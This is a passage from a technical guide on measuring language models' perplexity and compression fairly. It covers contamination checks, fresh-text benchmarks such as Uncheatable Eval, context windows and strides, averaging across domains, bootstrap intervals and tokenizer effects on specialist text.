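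Tests on whole datasets work better. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) presents one that needs only the model's probabilities. It checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's examples in their published order than in shuffled orders, which would be unlikely if the model had never seen the file. Reliably detecting a dataset that appeared only once in the training data remained an open problem. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compares the score on a test set with scores on text the model has certainly seen and text it can't have seen, all from the same source and in the same format. Both methods can reveal contamination, but neither can show that a public test set is clean.

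Public suites therefore lose value as they age. The alternative is to use text that didn't exist when the models were trained.

### Uncheatable Eval

*Uncheatable Eval* applies this idea to base models. *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval* (2024), the first release of its software, describes the test text as one or two weeks old. The project's data folder, Jellyfish042's *UncheatableEval*, has collections for every month from May to October 2024 and for January, April and July 2025. In their September 2026 paper, Kaifeng Tan, Yudong Li and Linlin Shen use text from July 2026 and promise regular updates without a fixed schedule.

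The July 2026 collection has 500 samples in each of 14 categories:

- Five of scientific papers: biology, computer science, mathematics, physics and other sciences
- Five from code repositories: C++, JavaScript, Python, other languages and Markdown documentation
- Four of general text: news, English fiction, and encyclopedia articles in English and in other languages

Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* lists its sources as arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, GitHub, BBC News, Wikipedia and the fan fiction site AO3. Biology preprints are the closest category to medicine, and there is no category for law.

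Tan and colleagues remove near duplicates and very short or garbled samples, and convert the text to one Unicode form. They then cut each sample so that it has at most 3,584 tokens with each of eight tokenizers. Every model can therefore score exactly the same text.

The measure is the compression rate, the compressed file's size as a percentage of the original, which equals 12.5 times the bits per byte. The overall score is the plain average of the 14 category rates. The cohort consists of 80 open models with between 135 million and 36 billion parameters. These had the best overall scores in their size groups:

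| Parameters | Best model | Compression rate (%) | Bits per byte | Rate on biology preprints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 billion | Gemma-4-31B | 6.00 | 0.480 | 6.43 |
| About 14 billion | RWKV7-G1J-13.3B | 6.31 | 0.505 | 6.62 |
| About 7 billion | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 6.59 | 0.527 | 6.67 |
| About 3 billion | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 6.98 | 0.558 | 6.99 |
| Under 2 billion | RWKV7-G1J-1.5B | 7.64 | 0.611 | 7.71 |

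Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base came second overall with 6.24. It was ahead of Gemma-4-31B on computer science, mathematics, physics and other scientific papers, level on biology, and behind on everything else. Across the cohort, a curve based only on parameter count accounts for 91.5% of the variation when all the text is pooled. It predicts a rate of 8.5% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 7.0% for one with 10 billion.

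The scores agree closely with accuracy on MMLU. The rank correlation is −0.884 for compression of scientific papers and code (95% confidence interval −0.942 to −0.783) and −0.871 for all 14 categories. It is negative because a lower compression rate is better. However, larger models do better on both measures, so the correlation is less informative about models of similar size. Tan and colleagues don't report a correlation with size held constant.

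They also acknowledge that they can't guarantee the text is unseen, because cutoff dates may be incomplete and copies may have appeared earlier. The risk also grows as newer models come out, since a model released in December 2026 could have trained on the July text.

### Newer models know more about the recent past

Fresh text removes most of the risk of memorization, but it favours models with later training cutoffs. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured this advantage by training pairs of 287-million-parameter models on equal amounts of text. In each pair, one model's training data ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from the same years as the test documents, 2018 and 2019, but not the test documents themselves. The table gives perplexity per word, from which the difference in loss can be calculated.

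| Text | Trained on text from the test period | Training ended in 2017 | Increase in perplexity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (public collection) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 5.1% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 2.5% |

Since both models scored the same text, their bits per byte would also differ by 2.0% to 5.1%. The gap widened with time and was especially large for names and numbers. On words that had recently become common, the older model's perplexity was 110, compared with 22 on all words. A medical corpus with many new drug names could show a similar effect.

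Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found the same pattern over a longer period. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web collections and tested each model on all the other years. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. The remaining loss grew with the gap between the training and test years, and it grew faster when the test text was the newer of the two.

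Their results also show that the age of the test text can affect which model an evaluator chooses. For each cutoff year, they compared a model trained on all earlier web text with one trained only on the last five years. Testing on the most recent year's text identified the model that would do better the following year 97% of the time. With five-year-old test text, this fell to 51% on web pages, about chance, but held steady on PubMed and arXiv, since scientific text seems to age more slowly.

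Recent knowledge is an advantage for someone who will use the model on new documents, so it should count. The lower loss is misleading only if the evaluator attributes it to a better design or a deeper understanding of the field.

### A gap between old and new text can have two causes

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 base models on text from 83 months between 2017 and 2023. Its Wikipedia set follows the same 500 articles from month to month. LLaMA-7B compressed the 2017–2022 versions slightly better than Mistral-7B, to 7.42% of their original size compared with 7.53%. On the 2023 versions, Mistral-7B did slightly better, at 7.64% compared with 7.75%. Most of LLaMA's training data dates from 2020 or earlier, and LLaMA came out seven months before Mistral.

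The gap was much wider for LLaMA-65B, the largest LLaMA model. In the results table, its rate rose from 3.57% to 4.67%, an increase of 31%, although the paper's text gives 20%. Outdated knowledge is unlikely to explain all of the increase. Across the whole period, LLaMA-65B's rate was half that of LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia but only 9% lower on arXiv papers. Such a large advantage on one widely copied source suggests that the model had memorized many of the older articles. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, also found that stronger models tend to decline faster on later text.

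All 14 models scored slightly better on arXiv papers from 2023 than on earlier ones. Li and colleagues suggest that academic writing changes little in style. A small gap between older and newer arXiv papers is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform equally well on recent news or code.

### Scores from different months are not comparable

Collections also differ in difficulty. Lazaridou and colleagues noticed that some months had longer documents and higher perplexities, so they compared models only within the same month.

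Uncheatable Eval provides a clear example. Two of its models have scores both on the July 2026 collection and on an earlier one, which the leaderboard showed in June 2026. These are their compression rates:

| Text | Gemma-4-31B, earlier | Gemma-4-31B, July | Change | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, earlier | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 3.08 | 3.16 | +2.5% | 3.26 | 3.33 | +2.2% |
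| JavaScript | 4.20 | 3.70 | −11.9% | 4.27 | 3.75 | −12.1% |
| Python | 4.73 | 4.15 | −12.3% | 4.92 | 4.24 | −13.7% |
| All 14 categories | 6.29 | 6.00 | −4.6% | 6.52 | 6.24 | −4.3% |

The models didn't change between the two tests, so the July text, or the way the developers prepared it, must have made prediction easier overall. Gemma is ahead on both collections, but comparing its earlier score of 6.29 with Qwen's July score of 6.24 would put Qwen first.

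Anchor models are models that an evaluator scores on every collection. Their weights stay the same, so a similar change in all their scores shows that the text has changed. Uncheatable Eval's data folder also allows the reverse comparison, because its maintainer has added newer models' scores to old collections.

The compression program gzip can serve as an additional check. It has no training data, so it can't be contaminated or go out of date. In Li and colleagues' data, the 2023 code was more repetitive than the older code and gzip compressed it 10% better, but every language model did worse on it. Gzip can't replace anchor models, however, because it detects only repetition within a file.

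### New documents can contain old or machine-written text

New documents can contain old text that the models have already seen. A court opinion issued yesterday may quote a statute from 1970, a new code repository may include a library that thousands of others have copied, and a new consent form may use standard wording. Removing duplicates within a collection doesn't remove passages that the models saw elsewhere.

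Recent text also includes more writing by language models. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector on two web collections and found that the estimated share of machine-written text was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards. Such detectors make mistakes, but the frequency of phrases typical of chatbots followed the same trend. Models trained on the output of the system that wrote a text might have lower perplexity on it, and this advantage would be hard to distinguish from better knowledge of the field.

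### A procedure for checking

The following steps combine the methods above.

1. Date every document by the earliest public version of its text. A journal article may have appeared as a preprint a year before.
2. Keep only documents that appeared after the latest training cutoff among the models. If a developer doesn't state a cutoff, use the date when the model was released.
3. Search public web collections for long passages from the remaining documents, and remove documents that consist mostly of copied text or templates.
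4. Assemble a set of older text from the same sources, with the same cleaning and similar document lengths. An existing public test set can serve if it meets these conditions.
5. Score all the models and several anchor models on both sets.
6. Compare each model's change in score with that of the anchors.

Estimating a cutoff from the model's behaviour is not a safe substitute in step 2. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles and looked for the month each model predicted best. For the RedPajama model, this was mid-2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were older versions. The best-predicted month therefore shows when most of the copies date from rather than when the training data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*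 (2026) applies the same method to five more models.

For step 6, the anchors' change corrects for the difficulty of the new text:

excess gap = (model's new score ÷ model's old score) ÷ (anchors' new score ÷ anchors' old score) − 1

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare models P and Q on two sets of medical abstracts, an old public test set from 2023 and a new set from October 2026. The scores are in bits per byte, and all the numbers are invented.

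| Model | Training cutoff | Old public set | New abstracts | Change | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | June 2025 | 0.800 | 0.816 | +2.0% | |
| Anchor 2 | June 2025 | 0.750 | 0.765 | +2.0% | |
| P | December 2025 | 0.700 | 0.714 | +2.0% | 0% |
| Q | March 2026 | 0.650 | 0.728 | +12.0% | 9.8% |

Q looks 7% better than P on the old set but is 2% worse on the new abstracts. The scores of P and the anchors all changed by 2%, so the new text is only slightly harder for them. Outdated knowledge can't easily explain Q's larger change, because Q has the latest cutoff and should have the smallest disadvantage. If Q's score had changed as much as the anchors' scores, it would have been about 0.714 on the old set instead of 0.650.

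To strengthen the case, the evaluator could score other 2023 abstracts from the same journals that were never part of a public test set. If P scored 0.701 on them and Q 0.715, Q's advantage would be confined to the public set, which would suggest that Q's training data contained repeated copies of that set. If Q also did unusually well on the other abstracts, it may have trained many times on the journals themselves. In either case, the new abstracts give the fairer comparison.

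Lazaridou and colleagues measured differences of 2% to 5% from time drift alone, so an excess gap of a few percent is not enough to suspect contamination. The method can also miss contamination if the anchors were trained on the old set, because their scores would then worsen along with those of the model under test. At least one anchor should therefore be a model with public training data, such as Pythia or OLMo, so that the evaluator can search that data for the old set.

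Anchors go out of date too. As their training data ages, their scores get worse on each new collection, which makes the text look harder than it is. The evaluator should add newer anchors from time to time and score the old and new anchors on at least one shared collection before retiring the old ones.

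## Scoring long documents and averaging the results

Two evaluators can score the same model on the same unseen documents and get different perplexities because they split long documents or average the results differently. Either choice can change which of two models scores better.

### The context window

A model can use only a limited amount of earlier text for each prediction. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens. An evaluator has to score any longer document in pieces.

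Biderman and colleagues consider a 4,500-token document and a model with a 2,048-token window. The simplest method uses separate windows, scoring tokens 1 to 2,048 in one pass, tokens 2,049 to 4,096 in another, and the last 404 in a third. The model then predicts token 2,049 from only one of the 2,048 tokens before it.

Predictions made from little preceding text are worse because the model lacks the earlier text that established the topic, names and style. *Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) calls this the "early token curse". In 1,024-token windows, about 94% of tokens have more than 64 tokens before them, compared with only about half in 128-token windows.

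Overlapping windows reduce the problem. The window moves forward by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride, and the program scores only the new tokens at the end. The rest of the window serves as context. A shorter stride gives each token more context but requires more passes through the model. For a 1,024-token window, the trade-off is:

| Stride | Least context for a scored token, after the first window | Cost relative to separate windows |
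|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (separate windows) | Almost none | 1 |
| 512 | 512 tokens | 2 |
| 256 | 768 tokens | 4 |
| 64 | 960 tokens | 16 |
| 1 | 1,023 tokens | 1,024 |

Some model designs can store and reuse earlier calculations, which avoids much of the extra cost.

Press and colleagues trained one model design with several window lengths and scored each model on Wikipedia text, both with non-overlapping windows and with a stride of 1. The last column is calculated from their perplexities.

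| Window (tokens) | Perplexity, separate windows | Perplexity, stride of 1 | Drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 | 5.9% |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 | 2.9% |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 | 2.1% |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 | 1.4% |

The 3,072-token model's loss is 0.8% lower than the 1,024-token model's with separate windows, but only 0.1% lower with overlapping windows. Most of the 3,072-token model's apparent advantage therefore came from having fewer window starts, not from making better use of distant text. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) reports the same cause for a method that lets models read longer inputs than they trained on. Most of that method's drop in perplexity came from avoiding the early token curse.

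A stride of 1 is rarely worth the extra computation. Press and colleagues' 3,072-token model processed 14,700 tokens per second with separate windows and 5 with a stride of 1, which is almost 3,000 times slower (the paper's text gives 300). A stride of 512 produced the same perplexity at 2,500 tokens per second. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stride of a quarter of the window, so scored tokens have an average of seven eighths of a window before them. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) uses much shorter strides relative to the window, from 10 tokens for a 2,000-token window to 400 for a 64,000-token one. This takes at least 160 times as much computation as separate windows, which may suit a study of context itself but is excessive for comparing models.

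Biderman and colleagues' evaluation software uses separate windows, partly because longer windows leave fewer tokens with little preceding context. This approach is reasonable when most documents fit in one window. A stride of a quarter or half the window is safer for books or long court opinions when the window is only a few thousand tokens.

### Gains that come from the scoring

In March 2026, OpenAI opened Parameter Golf, a contest to train a language model in ten minutes on eight GPUs. The model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes together, and the model's score was its bits per byte on web text. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses 1,430 scored submissions. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 in six weeks, partly because of changes to the scoring.

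Switching from separate 1,024-token windows to a stride of 64 lowered the score by 0.032, or 2.6%, without any change to the model. This was about a fifth of the whole improvement. The effect would be smaller for most current models, because the contest's first tokenizer averaged only 2.4 bytes per token, so its windows covered only about 2,500 bytes.

Other entrants use test-time training, which Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe as updating the model's weights on the evaluation text before scoring. If the program trains on a passage before scoring it, the score is contaminated. If it scores each passage before training on it, the score is a valid code length, but for a model that keeps learning during the test.

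Entrants also mixed the model's predictions with those of an n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short sequences. One version took its counts from recently scored text. Another, which falls back on shorter sequences when it has no count for a longer one, was most clearly associated with good scores. Among the 429 submissions below 1.10, those using it averaged 0.080 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.10). The submissions also differed in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't establish that the n-gram model caused the difference.

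Everyone in the contest could use all these methods. In a comparison of base models, the evaluator should keep the weights fixed, add no second predictor and use the same stride for every model. A published score that relied on such methods measures the whole system, so it isn't comparable with another model's score obtained without them.

### Equal token windows do not give equal context

A 2,048-token window gives some models more text than others, because the number of bytes per token depends on the tokenizer. On the mathematics papers in *Uncheatable Eval*, the models' tokenizers average between 3.144 and 3.864 bytes per token. The window therefore covers 6,439 bytes for one model and 7,914 for another, or 23% more.

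The benchmark's long-document results give a rough estimate of this effect. On mathematics papers, Qwen3-8B's compression rate falls by about 0.53 percentage points each time the position in the document doubles. An extra 23% is 0.3 of a doubling, which would lower the rate on such papers by 0.16 points, or 2.6% of its value. The real effect may be smaller, because later parts of a paper might be easier to predict for reasons other than context.

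The amount of context can also change how models rank. Tan and colleagues compared three designs on scientific papers. Qwen3-8B uses attention, which can draw on every earlier token in the window. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B is recurrent, so it compresses earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Falcon-H1-7B combines attention and recurrence. The table gives the difference from Qwen3-8B's compression rate in percentage points, and negative numbers are better.

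| Position in the document | Falcon-H1-7B | RWKV7-G1J-7.2B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 KiB | +0.025 | −0.067 |
| 16 to 32 KiB | −0.082 | +0.367 |

RWKV is the best of the three near the start of a paper and the worst further on. Evaluators should therefore use passages about as long as those the model will handle in practice.

The evaluator can give every model the same context by setting the window in bytes. The program cuts each document before tokenizing it, preferably at paragraph or line breaks, and gives every model the same pieces. For an average mathematics paper, 6,000-byte pieces would fit a 2,048-token window with either tokenizer. Passages full of symbols take more tokens, so the program should check that each piece fits. If the windows overlap, the earlier text supplied as context should also be the same for every model.

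A simpler option is to score only documents that fit entirely in every model's context window. This excludes few documents when all the models have long windows. If any model has a short window, it excludes the longest documents, and a set of court opinions without the long ones may no longer represent the domain.

Equal context is appropriate for comparing how well models predict from the same information. Someone choosing a model to read long contracts may instead want each model to use its full window, since a longer window is a real advantage for that task. The evaluator should report which comparison they made.

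### Document boundaries and start markers

Some evaluation programs join unrelated documents to fill each context window, as developers do in training. The model then predicts the start of one document with the end of another as context. Magnusson and colleagues point out that if both come from the same field, the earlier document acts as an example of that field's vocabulary and layout. The score then depends partly on which documents are next to each other.

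Joining documents also made perplexity much more variable in Magnusson and colleagues' test of Pythia-1.4B, and larger samples didn't reduce the variation. They suggest this may be because joining cuts documents at places that depend on the lengths of their neighbours. Scoring each document separately avoids this and is closer to how people use models.

The start marker belongs only at the beginning of each document, because putting one before every window would present the middle of a document as the beginning of a new one. In Biderman and colleagues' example, only the first window has a start marker, and each later window opens with the last token of the previous window. Some models are trained without start markers, so the evaluator should follow each model's training format. If the documentation doesn't give the format, the evaluator can score a small sample both ways to see whether the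 marker affects the results.

Errors in scoring long documents are easy to miss. Late in the Parameter Golf contest, entrants found that their evaluation code placed document starts one token off, which raised the scores of documents that began near a window boundary.

### Numerical precision and chat versions

Evaluators often run models with 16-bit numbers, or compress the weights to 8 bits or fewer to save memory. Paudel and Sheshappanavar note that 8-bit weights in the output layer noticeably worsened the contest's baseline model, because small errors there directly change the token probabilities. Comparing one model at 16 bits with another at 8 therefore measures the effect of compression as well as the difference in model quality.

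Rounding also matters after the model has run. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change an output in that range by up to about 0.06. These errors partly cancel over many tokens, but errors in a running total do not. Once a bfloat16 total reaches 512, adding a loss below 2 nats leaves it unchanged. The program should convert the outputs to 32-bit before calculating probabilities and sum the losses in 64-bit.

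The models should also be at the same stage of training. Chat versions have been trained further to follow instructions and answer in a certain style, which can raise their loss on ordinary documents even if their knowledge of the field is unchanged. *Uncheatable Eval* includes only base models because compression rates don't capture the abilities gained in that later training. However, Xuyang and colleagues note that some developers already mix instruction data into pretraining, so even a model labeled "base" may have been trained on it. If a developer has released only a chat version, an evaluator can score it on plain text without chat formatting, but should mark the result as not comparable with those of base models.

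### Pooled and domain averages

After scoring, the evaluator has a total loss and a byte count for every document. There are two common ways to combine them across domains:

pooled average = total bits in all domains ÷ total bytes in all domains

domain average = sum of the domains' bits per byte ÷ number of domains

The pooled average weights each domain by its amount of text, while the domain average weights all domains equally. In this invented example, a different model scores best under each average.

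| Medical text | Bytes | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full papers | 8,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Abstracts | 1,000,000 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Case reports | 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Pooled average | | 0.650 | 0.654 |
| Domain average | | 0.767 | 0.733 |

Model C is better on full papers, which make up 80% of the bytes, so its pooled average is 0.6% better than Model D's. Model D is better on abstracts and case reports, and its domain average is 4.3% better than Model C's. Both averages are valid. C is the better choice when full papers make up more than 75% of the text the model will handle, and D is better when they make up less, assuming the rest is split equally between abstracts and case reports.

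The best weights are therefore each domain's share of the text in the intended use, fixed before anyone sees the scores. These shares should be measured in bytes, because shares of tokens differ between tokenizers. Magnusson and colleagues show that losses for separate domains can be reweighted for any other mix without running the models again. Publishing the score and byte count for every domain lets readers apply their own weights.

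Averaging perplexities across domains can rank models differently from averaging losses. Suppose one model has losses of 2 and 4 nats per token on two domains, and another with the same tokenizer has 3.1 on both. The first model has the lower average loss, at 3.0, but its perplexities of 7.4 and 54.6 average 31.0, compared with 22.2 for the second model. Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so a high loss on one domain can outweigh low losses on the others.

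A single domain can dominate an average of perplexities. In Magnusson and colleagues' results for RedPajama, which average perplexities over seven domains, the C4 model's perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers determined nearly all of its average. If its perplexity on each of the other six domains had been 15, the average would have been about 55,900, whereas averaging the losses and then converting to perplexity would have given 64. An average of perplexities is useful for finding severe failures, but an average of losses or of bits per byte is better for ranking models.

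### How certain a difference is

A different sample of documents would give slightly different scores. Biderman and colleagues recommend significance tests for model comparisons and report 95% confidence intervals for their own experiments. When two models have scored the same documents, a confidence interval for the difference between their scores is more useful than a separate interval for each.

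In this invented example, models E and F have scored eight documents of 10,000 bytes each.

| Document | Model E | Model F | E minus F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

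The documents differ greatly in difficulty, but a document that is hard for E is also hard for F. The differences range only from 0.00 to 0.04. An evaluator can turn them into an interval by bootstrapping, which imitates the drawing of new samples:

1. Draw eight documents at random from the eight, allowing repeats.
2. Add up each model's total bits on the drawn documents, divide by their total bytes, and subtract F's result from E's.
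3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

The remaining results run from about 0.011 to 0.029. This interval excludes zero, so F's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which documents were chosen. If the evaluator had ignored the pairing and drawn separate documents for each model, the interval would have been about −0.11 to 0.15, which includes zero, and the evaluator would have found no clear difference between the models. This example uses eight documents to keep the arithmetic short, but bootstrap intervals from so few tend to be too narrow, which is another reason to score a few hundred per source.

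The program must draw whole documents because tokens in the same document are not independent. If a paper mentions a new drug 50 times and only one model predicts its name well, that model gains 50 times from a single piece of knowledge. Drawing individual tokens would count those gains as 50 separate pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where a model has the same advantage on all 2,500 tokens of every document, the interval would be 50 times too narrow.

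The same reasoning applies to groups of related documents. Files from one code repository share names and style, as do one judge's opinions, so the program should draw whole repositories or all of a judge's opinions together. For a domain average, it should draw documents separately within each domain and then average the results across domains, which keeps every domain's weight fixed.

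## How measurement choices reorder models on specialist text

Models of similar size often score within a few percent of each other on specialist text. On the biology preprints in *Uncheatable Eval*, for example, a curve based only on parameter count predicts a model's compression rate with a typical error of 0.23 percentage points, about 3% of the median rate. Changing the context window, averaging method or choice of text can shift a score by that much, and so can reorder two such models. The risk is greater on specialist text because tokenizers split technical names, formulas and code very differently.

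### What specialist text does to tokens

The table shows how different tokenizers split four short pieces of technical text. The chemistry and LaTeX examples come from Altıntaş and colleagues. The Python line comes from *CodeBPE*, and its count includes the line break. "Dihydrogen sulfur tetraoxide" is a systematic name for sulfuric acid.

| Text | Tokenizer | Pieces | Tokens | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
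| Dihydrogen sulfur tetraoxide | Gemma-2 | Di, hydrogen, sulfur, tetra, oxide | 5 | 5.6 |
| | GPT-2 | D, ih, yd, rogen, sulfur, tet, ra, oxide | 8 | 3.5 |
| H2SO4 | BLOOM | H2, SO4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| | GPT-2 | H, 2, SO, 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| `$m^{3}$` | Llama-3.2 | `$m` `^{` `3` `}$` | 4 | 1.8 |
| | XGLM | `$` `m` `^` `{` `3` `}` `$` | 7 | 1.0 |
| `for i in range(df.shape[1]):` | Loosest rule | `for i in range` is one piece | 6 | 4.8 |
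| | Strictest rule | Every word and symbol is separate | 14 | 2.1 |

Splitting a long name into more tokens doesn't necessarily change its total loss, but in practice keeping it as one token can lower the loss. Meister cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues in which giving a string its own token made it up to 17 times as probable as when it was split in two. That saves up to 4.1 bits each time the string appears. A tokenizer that keeps common drug names whole may therefore lower a model's bits per byte on medical text.

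Chemists also write molecules as strings of letters and symbols, in a notation called SMILES. According to *The Tokenization Bottleneck* (2025), these strings take a median of 41 tokens with Llama 3's tokenizer but only 10 with a vocabulary extended for chemistry, which has single tokens for common groups of atoms. If two models each needed 41 bits to encode such a string, the perplexity would be 2 with Llama 3's tokenizer and about 17 with the extended one.

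Numbers are hard to predict. GPT-4's tokenizer groups digits in threes, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7, while some other tokenizers keep every digit separate. However the tokenizer groups them, each digit that a model can only guess adds log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits to its total loss. That is almost six times the average for a byte of a biology preprint. If such digits made up 5% of a paper, they would account for 0.17 bits per byte of every model's score, which would narrow the percentage gap between strong and weak models.

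Citations combine predictable punctuation with names and numbers that a model can only recall from training. The six digits in "Roe v. Wade, 410 U.S. 113" add about 20 bits to the loss of a model that guesses them at random, and very little to the loss of one trained on many citations of the case. Long reference lists therefore favour models trained on the older literature, even when the document itself is new.

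Markup lowers the loss per token because it produces many short tokens that are easy to predict. Once a model has seen `$m^{3`, for example, the closing brace and dollar sign add little to the total loss. The number of tokens also depends on how an author writes a unit. With XGLM's tokenizer, the same unit takes three tokens as `m^3`, five as `$m^3$` and seven as `$m^{3}$`.

Formulas may also make the context window more important. Tan and colleagues compared three models on long scientific papers. As the models were given more of each paper, all three improved fastest on mathematics and slowest on computer science, perhaps because mathematicians define symbols early and reuse them throughout.

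In code, much of the difference between tokenizers comes from whitespace, most of which is line breaks and indentation. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) reports that whitespace makes up 13% to 18% of the tokens in code, depending on the tokenizer, but about 3% in Wikipedia text. Gemma-2's tokenizer averages 3.69 characters per token on code and 4.61 on Wikipedia, while Qwen2.5's averages 4.47 and 4.41.

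Keeping the layout of code is a better default than removing it before scoring, because programmers normally write code with it. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025) treats indentation and line breaks as removable in Java, C# and C++, where they rarely affect what a program does, but Python's syntax requires them.

### Bytes per token by field

Tan and colleagues measured the bytes per token of all 80 models in *Uncheatable Eval*. The bits per byte below are converted from the median compression rates. The last column gives the correlation between compression rate and bytes per token, controlling for model size.

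| Text | Median bytes per token | Range | Median bits per byte | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 4.78 | 4.06–5.00 | 0.618 | 0.002 |
| Other scientific papers | 4.62 | 3.99–4.90 | 0.573 | 0.080 |
| News | 4.60 | 3.99–4.83 | 0.694 | 0.100 |
| Biology preprints | 4.51 | 3.71–4.81 | 0.585 | 0.025 |
| English fiction | 4.31 | 3.76–4.50 | 0.844 | 0.114 |
| Physics papers | 4.26 | 3.71–4.56 | 0.583 | 0.063 |
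| English encyclopedia | 4.17 | 3.59–4.46 | 0.670 | −0.244 |
| Python | 3.69 | 2.96–4.04 | 0.432 | −0.245 |
| Markdown | 3.61 | 2.88–3.87 | 0.782 | −0.207 |
| Mathematics papers | 3.58 | 3.14–3.86 | 0.554 | 0.228 |
| JavaScript | 3.43 | 2.73–3.77 | 0.410 | −0.135 |
| Non-English encyclopedia | 3.38 | 1.88–4.17 | 0.732 | −0.527 |
| C++ | 3.36 | 2.72–3.73 | 0.340 | −0.194 |
| Other code | 3.34 | 2.75–3.68 | 0.420 | −0.175 |

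Computer science papers have the highest median token length, above news and fiction, so specialist prose doesn't always take more tokens. This is probably because the papers contain many long but common words, such as "performance" and "distribution", that tokenizers keep whole. Tokens are much shorter in mathematics and code. Token length also varies between tokenizers, with the highest figure 20% above the lowest for fiction, 30% for biology, 36% for Python and 122% for non-English articles. Two models that compress Python equally well could therefore differ by 36% in loss per token.

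Tan and colleagues fitted compression rate and bytes per token separately against the logarithm of the parameter count, then correlated the differences between the actual and fitted values. A lower compression rate is better, so a negative correlation means that models with longer tokens tend to do better than their size predicts. The correlation is negative for Python and more strongly negative for non-English articles. On mathematics papers, models with shorter tokens do slightly better. Biology and computer science show practically no relationship.

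Most of these correlations are too weak to interpret. Even with 80 independent models, a correlation would need a magnitude above about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level, and one or two false positives among 14 categories would not be surprising. These models are not independent, because about a third are Qwen or Gemma models, and models in one family often share a tokenizer and much of their training data. The values of 0.228 for mathematics and −0.245 for Python are therefore weak evidence of any pattern. Only the −0.527 for non-English articles is clearly large enough to need an explanation.

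Even that correlation doesn't prove that longer tokens improve prediction. A developer who wants a multilingual model will probably train both the tokenizer and the model on many languages. That training data may cause both the longer tokens and the better predictions in those languages.

*Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) isolated the tokenizer's effect by training models that differed only in their tokenizers, at about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Tokenizer choice made no consistent difference on English tasks, but it did on translation. After fine-tuning, a 350-million-parameter model with a multilingual tokenizer translated out of English better than a 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's tokenizer. The tokenizer may therefore explain part of the correlation on non-English articles, but these tests measured translation quality, not loss on running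 text.

### Rankings that changed

The following reversals all involve real models. Lower scores are better, and the model with the lower score changes in every row.

| What changed | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit: perplexity to normalized perplexity | Qwen 2.5 3B / Llama 4 Scout | 8.424 / 8.840 | 9.085 / 8.805 |
| Corpus: full biomedical papers to PubMed abstracts | GPT-3 ada / largest GPT-2 | 0.863 / 0.904 | 0.813 / 0.781 |
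| Corpus: all 14 categories to the ten of science and code | Falcon3-7B / Llama-2-7B | 7.60 / 7.59 | 6.54 / 7.09 |
| Date: Wikipedia from 2017–2022 to 2023 | LLaMA-7B / Mistral-7B | 7.42 / 7.53 | 7.75 / 7.64 |

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, changes the unit of comparison by correcting perplexity for the number of tokens, which reorders some models. Qwen 2.5 3B's perplexity was 4.7% lower than Llama 4 Scout's before the correction and 3.2% higher after it. Qwen 3 30B-A3B also fell behind Llama 3.1 8B, as its perplexity rose from 6.256 to 6.676 while Llama's stayed at 6.404. Both results are from WikiText-2, which is general text. Swaps could be more common on code, where tokenizers differ more.

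An overall score can be misleading for a specialist. Falcon3-7B compresses all ten categories of science and code better than Llama-2-7B, but it ranks behind overall because of one category, non-English encyclopedia articles, where its compression rate is 12.74%, compared with 8.98% for Llama-2. Without that category, Falcon3 leads with a rate of 7.20%, compared with 7.49% for Llama-2.

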